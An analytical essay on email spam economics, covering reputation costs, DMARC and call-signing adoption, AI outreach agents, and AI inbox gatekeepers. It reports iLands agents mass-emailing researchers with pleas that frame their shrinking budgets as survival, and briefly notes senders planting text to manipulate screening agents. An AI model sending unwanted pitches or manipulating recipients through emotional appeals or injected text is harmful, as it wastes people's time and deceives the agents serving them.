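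A sender with a bad reputation can buy a new name and start again, as Loder and colleagues pointed out in 2004. Friedman and Resnick (2001) modeled the consequences of such name changes in *The social cost of cheap pseudonyms*. In their model, many players are repeatedly paired at random, and each can cooperate or cheat. Anyone can drop a name and return as a newcomer. Cooperation survives if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from established players until they have a record.

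A simplified version for email shows why. Let b be the extra profit from abusing a name until filters block it, F the price of a new name, d the amount a sender loses per day by being treated as a newcomer, and T the number of days that this treatment lasts. Abuse doesn't pay if

F + dT > b

Suppose a burst of unwanted mail earns an extra $50 and a new domain costs $4.71, the average price of a malicious domain in the *INFERMAL* research. If providers trusted newcomers completely, the spammer would clear about $45 each time. If distrusted newcomers earn $3 a day less than established senders, providers have to distrust them for at least 16 days to make the burst unprofitable. An honest new firm also loses $48 over those 16 days, though it has done nothing wrong. It takes that loss only once, while the spammer takes it again with every new domain.

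Friedman and Resnick prove that no gentler arrangement that still deters cheats does much better when there are many players who have finite lives, can change names and occasionally make mistakes. The mistakes matter because, without them, a community could trust all newcomers and threaten to stop trusting everyone after the first offence, and that threat alone might keep people honest. Since people do make mistakes, the community would soon have to carry out the threat.

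They consider two ways around the problem. One is an entry fee, which lets established players trust newcomers because anyone who cheats must pay again, but it excludes people who have little to gain from joining. In the email example, the fee would have to exceed $50, a trivial amount for a software company but a lot for a parish newsletter. The other is a free identifier that nobody can replace, which requires some institution to make sure that each person gets only one.

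Google advises new senders to start with a small volume of mail to people who engage with it, then increase the volume slowly, because doubling it at once can lead to delays or a worse reputation. These limits act as dues for new senders, but the formula also shows how to avoid most of the cost. A patient sender can register names months ahead and build up their records in parallel, so that a replacement is ready whenever filters block the one in use. The sender loses little income while a spare name matures, so d is close to zero, and the cost of abuse falls back towards the registration fee plus the cost of some inoffensive mail.

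### From slow adoption to a condition of delivery

Before 2019, fewer than 5% of domains used DMARC, according to earlier studies cited by Länge and colleagues. A domain owner who publishes a strict policy mainly protects other people from forged mail, and risks having legitimate mail refused if the settings are wrong. SPF, which was older and simpler, had spread further. *Lazy Gatekeepers* (2025) found it on 60.2% of the million most popular domains in May 2023.

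Domain owners adopt the standards faster when they are ordered to. In 2017 the US government told its civilian agencies to adopt all three standards within a year and to set their DMARC policy to "reject". The share of agencies' domains with DMARC rose from about 14% to over 91% in eighteen months, according to *The Coverage Gap* (2026). Nobody can order every domain owner in the world to do the same, but a provider with a billion or more mailboxes can refuse mail from those who don't.

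In 2022, Gmail began requiring some form of authentication from all senders. *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* (Kumaran, 2023) reports that the number of unauthenticated messages Gmail users received then fell by 75%. The same post announced stricter rules for bulk senders, which took effect in February 2024 together with similar rules from Yahoo. A domain that sends about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts must use both SPF and DKIM, publish a DMARC record, match the domain in its From line to its SPF or DKIM domain, and include one-click unsubscribing in its marketing mail. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* adds that a domain that reaches this volume even once is permanently classed as a bulk sender. Yahoo applies its rules to senders of "a significant volume" and refuses to give a number.

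Google enforced the rules gradually. It began with temporary errors on a small share of messages and planned to start rejecting mail in April 2024, according to TechRadar's *Gmail is getting tough on spam*. It tightened enforcement again in November 2025. Microsoft introduced its own threshold of 5,000 messages on 5 May 2025. It had first planned to put failing mail in the junk folder, but shortly before the start it decided to reject such mail outright so that neither side would wonder why a message was in junk, according to Windows Report's *Microsoft brings strict rules for bulk sending of Outlook emails*. Microsoft's *Policies, Practices, and Guidelines* still describes the junk folder as the first step.

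According to Google figures reported in Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*, Gmail users received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024, or 265 billion fewer. If both numbers describe the same change, roughly 140 billion still arrived. The count of unauthenticated messages also falls when a sender adds a signature to an unwanted advertisement, even though the recipient still gets the advertisement.

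Domain owners usually did only what the new rules required. Gmail, Yahoo and Microsoft all accept a DMARC policy of "none". EasyDMARC's *2026 DMARC Adoption & Enforcement Report* (2026) found valid records on 29.1% of the 1.8 million most popular domains in 2023 and on 52.1% in early 2026, but fewer than half of those records included an instruction to act on forgeries. Berezin's *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail* found much the same in July 2026. The most common record, on 58,064 domains, was "none" with no request for reports. Palisade's *State of DMARC 2026* (2026) shows that only the largest sites differ much.

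| Measured | Domains | Publish DMARC | Share of those that enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025, Länge and colleagues | Top 100,000 | 56% | 47% |
| Early 2026, EasyDMARC | Top 1.8 million | 52% | 44% |
| July 2026, Berezin | Top million | 46% | 47% |
| August 2026, Palisade | Top 1,000 | 72% | 83% |

The lists and definitions differ slightly, and all but the first come from people who work in the email business, but the results agree closely. Few owners seem to revisit a record after publishing it. Länge and colleagues checked the same 100,000 domains every day for eight months in 2025, and 89% never changed category. Berezin found that the share of domains enforcing a policy fell by 0.44 percentage points in a month. *Exposure and remediation in the French maritime sector* (2026) reports that 60% of 129 organisations had no enforced policy, so criminals could still forge their names.

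The providers' demands probably account for much of the growth. Red Sift's *2.3 million organizations embrace DMARC compliance* counted 2.32 million new adopters between February and December 2024, more than double the pace of the same period in 2023. At the earlier pace, somewhat under half of them would have adopted it. In an EasyDMARC survey reported in MediaPost's *Discovering DMARC*, 77% of recent adopters said that Google and Yahoo had influenced them directly or indirectly. Red Sift and EasyDMARC sell DMARC services and gain from the rules, but the halt at "none" also suggests outside pressure, since owners who adopted DMARC to stop forgeries would have had good reason to go further. DMARC's technical merits can't explain the jump, because the standard had been available for twelve years. It gained standards-track status only in May 2026, with *Domain-Based Message Authentication,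 Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026), whose second editor is the long-standing critic of e-postage.

### One complaint in a thousand

Google's rules also limit spam complaints, which reflect whether people want the mail. Each day, Google calculates a sender's spam rate, the percentage of its messages that recipients manually mark as spam. Bulk senders should stay below 0.1% and never reach 0.3%. A higher rate makes Gmail more likely to put their mail in the spam folder. Above 0.3%, they also lose access to Google's help with delivery problems until their rate has stayed below that level for seven days in a row.

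For a sender of 5,000 messages a day, those limits are five and fifteen complaints. *AI is turning B2B outreach into a tragedy of the commons*, an article from a sales-outreach firm in The Next Web, observes that this leaves little room for error and concedes that no technical system can make an unwanted message wanted.

The limits are poorly suited to outreach agents. An agent that writes to 200 people a day never counts as a bulk sender, and a firm that wants to write to 20,000 can spread the messages over many domains, since Google adds up messages from subdomains but not from separately registered domains. At 200 messages a day, the complaint rate is also mostly noise. A single complaint makes it 0.5%, so a sender with an acceptable true rate of 0.1% would still show 0.5% or more on about 18% of days.

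The rules also leave out most business mail. Google applies its rules to mail sent to personal Gmail accounts but not to the business accounts it sells, and Microsoft's rules cover only its consumer services. A firm selling software to other firms mostly writes to addresses that neither set of rules covers, although both companies filter that mail in other ways.

Complaint rates also depend on people looking at their mail. If a screening agent archives a pitch before the recipient sees it, nobody reports it as spam, and the pitch doesn't hurt the sender's reputation.

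### Signed telephone calls

Telephone networks had the same weakness as email, because a caller could make any number appear on the recipient's screen. The United States addressed this with a pair of standards called STIR/SHAKEN. The caller's phone company attaches a signed statement to the call with the calling number, the number called, the time and a level of attestation. The recipient's phone company checks the signature and can use the result to label or block the call.

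| Attestation | What the signing company vouches for |
|---|---|
| A (full) | It knows the customer, and the customer has the right to use the number |
| B (partial) | It knows the customer but has not confirmed the right to the number |
| C (gateway) | It knows only where the call entered its network |

US law required authentication for phone calls, as Gmail did for email. Congress passed the TRACED Act in December 2019, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) required large phone companies to sign calls by the end of June 2021 and extended the duty to smaller ones over the next two years. Coverage remained incomplete because older telephone equipment drops the signature. TransNexus, which sells call-signing software, found in 2024 that only around two in five calls still had a signature when they reached the recipient's network.

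Robocalls, or automated calls with a recorded message, did not become rarer. The call-blocking company YouMail estimates that Americans received 58.5 billion of them in 2019, 45.9 billion in 2020 (when the pandemic closed many call centres), 50.5 billion in 2021, 55 billion in 2023 and 52.8 billion in 2024. These totals include calls people want, such as reminders from pharmacies and schools. They also don't isolate the effect of signing, because many calls arrive unsigned and there might have been even more robocalls without it. Still, they offer little evidence that verifying numbers reduces the volume by itself.

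A telemarketer can rent a number and use it honestly. Its calls then qualify for level A, however much people dislike them. When too many recipients block the number, the telemarketer can cheaply rent another, just as an email sender can cheaply register a new domain name.

Attestation has a further weakness that email authentication lacks, because a phone company signs calls for customers and earns money from those calls. The shop in the earlier example signs its own email, so it damages its own reputation if it signs spam. In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a call in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting in the primary. The calls displayed the number of a former state party official, but Lingo Telecom had signed them at level A, and it later paid a $1 million penalty.

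The signature did help investigators find the company, and companies are harder to replace than numbers. The FCC keeps a database of phone companies that have filed plans to limit robocalls, and other phone companies must refuse traffic from any company not listed. In August 2025 the FCC removed more than 1,200 companies from the database. As with Gmail, the effective threat is that the rest of the network will stop accepting a sender's traffic.

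### Who gets shut out

Publishing the three authentication records is easier for a professional spammer, who does it routinely, than for a club secretary who has never heard of them. In a survey by the email company Mailgun, more than a third of senders did not know about the Google and Yahoo rules, although awareness was much higher among bulk senders.

People who run their own mail servers have the most trouble. In a comment on Berezin's article, Sean Kamath, who runs two for his family, writes that Gmail usually marks his mail as spam and that Hotmail tells him he is on a blocklist. He hesitates to publish a stricter DMARC policy in case it makes things worse. Berezin finds that the share of popular mail-receiving domains that run their own server fell from 44.6% in 2016 to 22.4% in July 2026, and that Google and Microsoft together now receive the mail for 38.6%. Convenience explains much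 of the decline, which began long before the bulk-sender rules, but each move to a large provider leaves fewer people outside to object to such providers' rules. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, argue that inboxes improved while users' organised ability to challenge filtering practices collapsed.

Senders who follow the rules can still be blocked. In the comments under Microsoft's *Strengthening Email Ecosystem* (2025), one business reported that Outlook had been refusing some of its mail for days even though the mail passed SPF, DKIM and DMARC. Another user suggested that the domains might not match, but a DMARC pass should have ruled that out. Yahoo lets senders ask for a review but keeps no list of approved senders and never guarantees delivery. Google considers requests for help only from bulk senders that meet every requirement, which excludes anyone running a family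 mail server.

Google also tells senders in its guidelines not to email anyone who has not signed up. Read literally, that rules out every first contact, including one from a stranger who has found an error on the recipient's website. Google can't enforce the rule that strictly, and one polite message from an established address will probably arrive. An outreach agent with fifty domains aging in reserve will have such an address, but a person who needs to write this week from a new domain won't.

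## Senders delegate to AI agents, 2023 to 2026

For most of email's history, a firm that wanted to reach strangers could send everyone the same message or pay somebody to write to each person. From 2023, language models took over much of the writing. By 2026, agents were also choosing recipients, finding their addresses, sending the messages and handling the replies.

### From finding a recipient to following up

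The sales agents that The Next Web describes first research a company and look for a sign that it might buy soon, such as new funding or a new executive. They then write an email based on that sign, schedule follow-ups, assess any replies and pass the promising ones to a human salesperson. Microsoft and the sales software company HubSpot both market agents for this kind of work.

*An "AI Agent" is begging us to buy their D&D module* (Codega, 2026) follows one agent through its public notes. Valdris, which runs on the agent platform iLands, had produced a five-page Dungeons & Dragons adventure and offered it for about $2.50. On 11 September 2026 it emailed Rascal, a games news site, to ask for an announcement. The next day it read the guidelines of another site, EN World, found that they excluded AI-generated work, and did not contact the site. Three days later it looked up contact details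 for three more outlets. On 16 September Valdris recorded that "Rascal News said no today", after somebody at Rascal replied with the site's policy against AI work.

The email had disclosed that Valdris was an AI, but the person who replied hadn't realised. Rascal's staff therefore spent time on a refusal, while the sender's side may have needed no human time after the first instruction. Codega thinks the agent's owner probably told it to make something and market it. Codega considers the adventure unusable because it gave beginners' characters three dragons to deal with and included no statistics for any creature.

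At the $24 an hour assumed earlier, a person who spent five minutes writing that pitch would have used up $2 of the $2.50 price. Delegation removes that cost, and probably also some of the embarrassment that stops people from promoting a bad product or writing again to someone who hasn't answered. In *Robots Are Ruining My Inbox, Too*, Heer (2026) mentions a sender who pointed out that they were emailing him for the third time since early October, each time about a completely new app. These messages have no unsubscribe link because Heer is not on a mailing list, so he has to reply to each sender to stop the emails.

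Many of the senders are people outside sales departments. *Laying it on thick* (Sloan, May 2026) reported a sharp rise in emails that looked as if the sender had told an AI, in a single prompt, to find 500 writers and YouTubers, write each a customised email about the sender's new project and send it from the sender's account. Some of the projects were hobbies, and a hobbyist would have been unlikely to write 500 individual letters before AI agents could do it.

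### iLands in August and September 2026

On iLands, users create AI characters that talk to each other, publish things and look for paid work. According to Kgomo's summary of its documentation, an agent can get an email address of its own and, if its permissions allow, look things up online and write to people.

The agents also cost money to run. The founder, Kaixin Tang, gave the figures in a statement posted by Smith (2026), a freelance writer. The platform's "tokens" are a unit of account, not the fragments of text that model providers charge for, and 1,000 of them represent about $1 of computing. A new agent starts with 3,000 to 10,000 tokens and spends about 230 a day on average, so its first balance lasts two to six weeks, after which it needs income. One $20 sale would keep an average agent running for nearly three months.

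Tang said there were more than 27,000 agents. An agent whose balance reaches zero enters "Deep Rest", from which it can recover, and only 173 were in that state. Many of the emails made running out of money sound much worse. *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes an agent called Yun, whose profile picture looked like a child. Yun wrote that its shrinking budget "makes looking for work a survival mechanic for me".

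Tangermann's publication, Futurism, received more than a dozen such emails between early August and 15 September. They became much more frequent in September. In Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026), Smith counted over a dozen in three days. One, from an agent named Leo Ashford, corrected a myth about the origin of the "404" error message in a poem on Smith's website and offered to do similar research for him. The usual price in these emails was about $25. Smith, who does such research for a living, found the offer insulting.

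*AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (Koebler, 2026) lists other offers by agents to check an article's facts for $20, describe what Street View shows, point out small errors in out-of-print maps, watch exposed surveillance cameras and explain what an AI agent is. One agent sent a story tip that AI agents were selling and "almost nobody's buying". Koebler notes that Dan Goodin of Ars Technica had also reported on the emails.

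Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University who studies whether AI systems could be conscious, may have been the worst affected. He noticed the first email on 9 September and told Koebler that he had received roughly 40 within a week, some less than half an hour apart. Nearly all opened by mentioning his research. Most asked for a donation or paid work, and a few only asked questions.

Tang apologised to Sebo and said that a review had found "no platform directive or human orchestration behind these emails". That may well be true. An agent looking for somebody who might care about its situation would search for research on AI consciousness and find Sebo, and thousands of others could do the same independently. Sebo's inbox filled up as it would in an organised campaign, but no single agent needed to send in bulk, and each could write a different message.

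Despite this explanation, iLands still bears some responsibility, because it had given its agents email accounts and a reason to look for outside money. Tang told Sebo that the company was still reviewing limits on sending rates, controls to stop further contact and ways to keep several agents from approaching the same person. An ordinary sales team avoids such duplicate approaches by keeping a shared list of the people it has contacted.

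The company also added an unsubscribe link. Smith had complained that the emails broke CAN-SPAM, the American law that requires commercial email to offer a way to opt out. According to favour_ilands, in *I checked the "AI agents are spamming inboxes" story at the source*, Smith updated his article on 14 September to say that the latest email had a link. Koebler confirmed that recipients could use it to refuse one email or everything from iLands. (The favour_ilands post is itself the work of an iLands agent, and it ends by offering to check claims for readers.)

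Because the agents all wrote through one company, a single link could cover every one of them, and iLands is easy to block. Other agents have no such company behind them. The agent that wrote to Schneier from its own mail server said it had 24 hours to turn $4.75 into $10 and had not needed to buy a domain. It reported that receiving servers had accepted six of its seven messages. If a hundred people each ran an agent like that, a recipient would have to refuse each one separately.

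Nobody has published the total number of emails that iLands agents sent. The available counts come from journalists and academics. These people are easy to find, and the agents had particular reasons to approach them, so their counts don't show what happened to ordinary email users.

### Few sales, and fewer replies

Yun had gone 26 days without an order. An agent whose email appears in Things That Caught My Attention's *Dan, stop encouraging it* (2026) had sold nothing in 18 days and gave this as a reason to take an interest in it. Agents may mention their failures because doing so makes a better appeal, but Koebler also found that their lack of income was a popular subject.

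The platform iLands presents some successes on its own page, *The User-Generated Agent Network*. An agent called Pip wrote to the philosopher Henry Shevlin and received a paid commission. Another, Zack Addy, wrote to the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, who shared the letter. Zack Addy became the first agent with verified earnings in dollars. A third won a $105 contract to improve a business's visibility in local searches. These three are among 20 featured agents, out of 77,508 active on 23 October. Pip and Zack Addy also benefited from their novelty to people interested in AI, which later agents can't count on.

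By Tang's figures, the platform was far from paying for itself. At 23 cents a day each, 27,000 agents use about $6,200 of computing daily, which would take 310 outside sales a day at $20 each to cover. Tang said the company was paying much of the cost. In the congestion model, senders stop entering when another message is no longer profitable, but this limit doesn't apply while an investor or a hobbyist covers the loss. The number of agents appears to have almost tripled between Tang's statement and late October, despite the complaints.

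The data on commercial outreach are better. Belkins, the firm behind the article in The Next Web, analysed more than 7.5 million cold emails from 2025. Replies as a share of all emails sent to new contacts fell from 0.50% in the first half of the year to 0.40% in the second, with a low of 0.35% in December.

If each half of the year had about the same number of emails, those rates mean roughly 18,750 and 15,000 replies, a difference far too large to be chance. But AI was not necessarily the cause. Belkins lists the economy, the season, the choice of recipients and filtering as other possible influences. Its earlier studies calculated the rate differently, so they can't show whether replies also fell in the second half of previous years. Belkins sells outreach, so it has an interest in how people read these numbers, though reporting a fall in replies doesn't obviously help its sales.

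Whatever the cause, the decline affects senders very differently. They had to send 200 emails to get one reply in the first half of the year and 250 in the second.

| Cost of one email | Cost per reply at 0.50% | Cost per reply at 0.40% |
|---|---|---|
| $2, five minutes of a person's time | $400 | $500 |
| 5 cents, an agent that researches | $10 | $12.50 |
| Half a cent, an agent with notes | $1 | $1.25 |

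If each reply costs another $100, a firm whose staff write every email by hand may give up, while a firm with agents can send 25% more emails with little extra effort. If falling replies drive out the senders who put the most effort into each message, the average message gets worse and replies may fall further.

### What a tailored message used to show

Recipients had good reason to read a letter that somebody had plainly written for them. Suppose a sale is worth $20 to a sender, and researching the recipient and writing the letter costs $2. The letter is worth sending only if the chance of a sale is better than one in ten. A recipient could therefore infer that a stranger had looked at their work and thought them a likely customer. When the same letter costs half a cent, any chance better than one in 4,000 is enough, so the recipient can infer almost nothing from receiving it.

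The software developer Paul Kafasis, whom Heer quotes, used to think a fairly long, well-written email was probably worth a look because it had taken effort. He now finds that such emails overwhelm his spam filters. According to The Next Web, mentioning a recipient's new funding or podcast appearance now shows only that the sender "has access to software". Sloan prefers the old identical mailings because the new emails feign interest by referring to obscure parts of the recipient's work.

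A message that takes little effort to produce can still be useful. Leo Ashford was right about the 404 myth, but Smith could find that out only by reading and checking his message. The effort visible in a letter used to help people decide what to read.

### Cover letters on Freelancer.com

Job applications allow a better test of this loss, because researchers can see who applied, who got the job and whether they finished it. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) uses records from Freelancer.com, where employers post small coding jobs and workers reply with a short proposal and a price, mostly between $30 and $250. A language model rated how closely each proposal fitted the job. The site's click data showed how long workers spent on each application and, from April 2023, whether they had used the site's AI writing tool.

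Before AI writing became common, making a proposal one standard deviation more tailored raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26. Employers had good reason to value tailoring, because more tailored proposals had taken more effort, and effort predicted whether the worker would complete the job. After AI writing spread, employers' willingness to pay for a tailored proposal fell sharply. Among proposals written with the site's AI writing tool, the more tailored ones had taken less effort, and tailoring no longer predicted whether a hired worker would finish the job.

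Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same site with a simpler measure of tailoring, based on the words a letter shares with the job advertisement. They compared workers who gained access to the AI tool with workers who did not, before and after its introduction. Access made letters more tailored and brought more responses from employers. But letters across the site became less informative. The correlation between tailoring and responses fell by 51%, and employers gave more weight to workers' past records.

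Galdin and Silbert estimated who gains and who loses with a model based on Michael Spence's theory of signalling. In the theory, a signal works if able people find it easier to send than others do. In the model, able workers find it easier to write a good proposal, so they put in more effort and on average send better ones. Employers see the proposal, the price and the worker's profile, but not the worker's ability or effort. Using data from before AI writing spread, the researchers first worked out how a worker's price and effort affected the chance of being hired. They then inferred what ability and costs would make each worker's choices sensible. Finally, they simulated the same market without informative proposals.

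| Outcome | Change when proposals carry no information |
|---|---|
| Hiring of the most able fifth of workers | −19% |
| Hiring of the least able fifth | +14% |
| Average wage | −5% |
| Share of jobs filled | −1.5% |
| Workers' total gain | −4% |
| Employers' total gain | up by less than 1% |
| Combined gain | −1% |

The most able workers lose because they tend to have slightly higher costs, so they do badly when they can compete only on price. Although employers valued a worker at the 80th percentile of ability $97 more than one at the 20th, the effect on them is small because they hire worse workers but pay less.

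These figures describe an extreme case. Cui, Dias and Ye found that the connection between letters and employers' responses had weakened by about half, while the simulation removes all the information in letters. The simulation also gives employers no new way to judge applicants, such as a short paid test. Employers did turn to past records, but these may be a poor substitute for letters. New workers have no record, and Galdin and Silbert estimate that everything visible in a worker's profile, including reputation on the site, explains only about 3% of the variation in ability.

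The problem is probably worse in unsolicited email than in this market. An employer on Freelancer.com has asked for applications, needs to hire someone, and pays less when cover letters stop being useful. Someone who receives 40 tailored pitches in a week asked for none of them and can ignore them all, including one that a person spent an hour writing.

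## Recipients delegate to AI agents, 2024 to 2026

People who ignore every message from strangers save time but miss the few worth reading, which gatekeeping agents offer to find. In *Why Can’t AI Empty My Inbox?*, Newport describes giving one such agent, Cora, control of the address that readers of his newsletter write to. Marketing firms had filled the inbox with announcements, and he kept missing his readers' notes. Cora left the messages that needed a response in the inbox and summarised the rest in two briefings a day. After a four-day trip in late 2025, he found 24 new emails, all relevant.

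An ordinary spam filter mostly checks whether a message resembles mail that many people have reported. It would probably let through a uranium announcement, which a mining journalist might want. A gatekeeping agent can judge whether a particular person needs the announcement this week, because it may have access to that person's calendar, contacts, past mail and plans. It can also summarise the message, ask the sender a question or write a reply.

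### From arrival to reply

Suppose a stranger emails Alice, who runs a small theatre, to say that her booking page is charging customers twice. Her agent might handle the message like this:

1. It receives the message. Alice's email provider usually filters her mail first, and if the warning lands in the junk folder, the agent may never look there.
2. It checks who the sender is and finds no record. It would find none for an old friend with a new address either, and it could take a criminal for a friend if the criminal had broken into the friend's account.
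3. It reads the message alongside Alice's mail, calendar and instructions. It may misunderstand the problem, or rely on an old note that she has closed the booking page. Some senders also include text meant to manipulate the agent.
4. It decides whether to show the message now, hold it for a briefing or archive it. Alice has told it to hide unsolicited criticism of her website, because so many outreach agents open with some. Her instruction also covers this stranger.
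5. It summarises the message. "A visitor sent feedback about the website" would be accurate, but Alice would probably not open it.
6. If Alice lets it, it writes back. It might ask for a screenshot, which an outreach agent would supply in seconds and a busy theatregoer might not. It might also promise a refund or mention that Alice is abroad.

The warning is useful to her only if it gets through the first five steps. If each step handles 98% of wanted messages correctly and the errors are independent, about one wanted message in ten fails to get through all five.

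Alice's corrections may not fix this. An agent that learns only from her reactions gets feedback on the unwanted messages it lets through but not on the wanted messages it blocks, so it may become stricter than she would like.

### What people can use

With 3 billion users (Lichtenberg 2026, *Google's guru of Gmail*), Gmail is in the best position to become a gatekeeper. Its AI Inbox briefing lists things to do, such as paying a bill due tomorrow, and gives priority to important people. According to Google's *Gmail is entering the Gemini era*, it identifies these people from the user's frequent correspondents and contact list, neither of which helps a stranger, and from relationships it can infer from the content of messages.

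Google first offered AI Inbox to a group of testers. Google's *Learn about Gemini features in Gmail* lists it only for AI Ultra subscribers, in English in the United States, while a Google product page lists it for most subscribers on three paid plans and some business customers. By either account, it reaches a small share of Gmail's users.

AI Inbox sorts and summarises mail, while Muse and Dots can also send it. Meta launched Muse, a personal assistant, in the United States on 8 September 2026. *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (Ortutay, 2026) explains that an agent of this kind could in theory take a colleague's message, work out a reply and send it unaided. But according to Meta's *Introducing Muse*, users decide whether Muse can only read their email or also send it, and Muse checks with them before sending. A separate agent, the Sentinel, must approve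 all of Muse's actions before they reach the internet.

Users can also give Muse its own email address and pass it selected messages (Bell, 2026, *How to set up a dedicated email address for your Muse*). This protects their privacy, but Muse can't do much gatekeeping if it sees only the messages they have already picked out.

On 2 December 2026, OpenAI made its Dots agents available to personal accounts on a $20-a-month plan. They had previously required a plan starting at $100 a month, as Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*. Dots can monitor a connected inbox, and in October OpenAI added a connection to Apple's iCloud Mail (Voorhees, 2026, *OpenAI Adds iCloud Calendar and Mail Plugins and Dot Texting*). Dots will soon have their own addresses, so that people can copy them into a discussion about when to meet.

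Users choose what a dot may do on its own, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also describes custom rules that users can write and a separate check before the dot acts. OpenAI is similarly cautious about email in its agents for workplace teams, and *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* gives sending an email as an example of a sensitive step.

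Senders can use the same product. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* suggests that a dot could help build a website for a side business and then keep looking for leads. If the business contacts those leads, another customer's dot may have to screen the messages.

Since 2018, some of Google's Pixel phones have been able to answer a call with a synthetic voice, ask who is calling and why, and show the owner a transcript. In 2025, Apple added a similar iPhone feature that asks unknown callers for a name and a reason before the phone rings. Like challenge-response email, these features make strangers do a little work. An email challenge can go to an innocent person whose address was forged, but call screening questions the actual caller even if the number is forged. The phone can't verify the answer, and an outreach agent that makes calls can answer as easily as a person.

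### How often screening goes wrong

*SpaLLM-Guard* (2025) tested language models as spam filters for text messages, giving the models instructions but no examples. A 70-billion-parameter model from Meta's Llama family caught 98.4% of the spam but correctly classified only 47.4% of the legitimate messages. OpenAI's GPT-4 correctly classified 99.8% of the legitimate messages but missed 14.3% of the spam.

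In the congestion model, a filter could let through at most 10% of unwanted messages and still discourage senders whose messages cost them five cents each. For senders whose messages cost half a cent, the limit was 1%. GPT-4's error rate was too high to discourage either group. Llama's was low enough to discourage the five-cent senders, but the filter's owner would have lost more than half of all legitimate messages.

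Current models would probably do much better on the same test, but the test is easier than a gatekeeping agent's job. A text message about a fake prize is spam no matter who receives it, while a well-researched pitch may be useful to one recipient and a nuisance to another.

*Measure Before You Train* (2026) compares eleven systems on 231 real emails, in Italian and English, from a personal inbox. One task was to identify the sender's relationship to the inbox's owner. A language model that worked from the text scored 0.60 out of 1. Another program looked up the relationship already recorded for the contact. It was right 98.6% of the time for emails whose sender had appeared before, which made up 55% to 63% of the total. For the others, it assumed the most common relationship, and its overall accuracy fell to 86%.

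Those figures imply that it was right about roughly two-thirds of the new senders, and only because most of them belonged to the same category, since it had no information about them individually. The sample is small and one person's mail may be unusual, but the result supports the worry that first contacts are the hardest to judge.

Nobody seems to have published a good figure for how often these agents block wanted first contacts, so the best evidence comes from personal accounts. Newport's is the most relevant because many of the messages he wanted came from readers he had presumably never met. He writes that Cora is sometimes "overzealous" and filters messages it should have left alone, but he gives no count. He finds these messages in the briefings and doesn't much mind, since nothing sent to that address is urgent.

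Siegler (2026), in *Blame My AI Agent*, is more enthusiastic. He has been testing Muse, Dots and Anthropic's Claude Duet on his email, and thinks they are very good at recognising what matters. He always rejects the replies they draft because he wants to know what he is telling people. At first he also checked the inbox himself, but after a few months he became comfortable leaving it to the agents. His early checks are some evidence that the agents work, but his continuing satisfaction is weaker evidence because someone who stops looking for missed messages will find fewer of them.

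### Who notices, and who answers for it

Sometimes a sender who gets no reply writes again or telephones. This mostly helps senders Alice would not want to hear from. An outreach agent can schedule five follow-ups with almost no effort, while a stranger who wrote to do her a favour will probably assume that she isn't interested.

The owner can also check the agent's records. Meta promises a complete audit trail of what Muse has done and plans to do, and a dot's profile lists what it is monitoring and what it has finished. These records make it easy to trace a message that the owner already suspects is missing. To find one they don't suspect is missing, the owner has to search the archive, which is the job the agent was supposed to remove.

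Checking a sample is less work but finds little. Suppose Alice receives 2,000 messages in a day and would want ten of them. Her agent shows her twenty, including seven of the ten, and archives the rest. If she checks 100 of the 1,980 archived messages at random, she has about a 14% chance of finding any of the three she missed. She would do better to check the ones the agent was least sure about, provided that the agent makes more mistakes when it is less sure.

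Siegler expects "my AI agent didn't flag this for me" to become a common excuse. Senders can't check whether a recipient ignored a message or never saw it, so recipients can blame the agent to avoid an awkward refusal. If senders accept the excuse, recipients also have less reason to fix an agent that really does lose messages.

Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which almost every American state has adopted, parties who have agreed to deal electronically have normally received a message once it enters a system they use for such messages and can retrieve it from. This holds even if no person knows the message has arrived. A tenant whose agent archives a landlord's notice would therefore have a poor defence in saying they never saw it. If the agent archives a useful tip from a stranger, the stranger usually has no claim on the recipient, and both lose out, often without knowing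 it.

### Inboxes improved, but for whom?

An agent can misjudge what its owner wants, and it may also serve the interests of the company that runs it. For signs of what to expect, Gamba and colleagues studied the history of four technologies that promised to act for users: spam filters, ad blockers, recommender systems and robo-advisors (automated investment services). They argue that the important decisions about whom these tools served were often made as technical choices, which hid that there was anything to argue about. They call this depoliticisation.

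Ad blockers are the clearest example. Volunteers maintained public lists of advertising addresses, and anyone who disagreed with a list could copy and change it. In 2019 Google, which sells advertising, announced that it would change how extensions work in its Chrome browser. Extensions had been able to inspect each request for a web page's contents and cancel it. Now they must give Chrome their filtering rules in advance, and Chrome limits how many they can use. Google said the change improved security and speed. Google did not ban any ad blocker, but blockers lost some capabilities, though their developers disagree about how much. The popular blocker uBlock Origin still works fully on Firefox, which kept the old system, so the difference comes from the browser and not from the volunteers' lists.

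Spam filtering has a similar history, but no equivalent of Firefox emerged. When volunteers ran the blocklists, administrators argued in public about who should be listed and how to get off a list. The lists had serious faults, such as blocking whole regions or providers because of a few spammers. Large providers then took over the work and built their criteria into private classifiers, and senders get no explanation of the results. M3AAWG, an industry group that restricts membership and keeps its proceedings private, became the main place to discuss standards. Users got cleaner inboxes, but people who objected to the filtering lost the places where they could challenge it.

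A simpler explanation is that better classifiers won, because only large providers had enough data to keep up with spam from botnets. Publishing the filtering criteria would also have helped spammers evade them. On this view, users preferred the mailboxes with less spam, and nobody took power from them.

Gamba and colleagues accept that classifiers coped better with this kind of spam, but argue that this doesn't explain why the means of challenging decisions had to disappear. They admit that their cases can't settle whether the improvement required it. The classifiers' better performance probably accounts for most of the centralisation, but it doesn't explain why a provider with a secret classifier couldn't also offer an independent appeal to a small firm it has blocked by mistake. Ordinary users may never have had much power, since the people who ran and debated the blocklists were mostly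 administrators.

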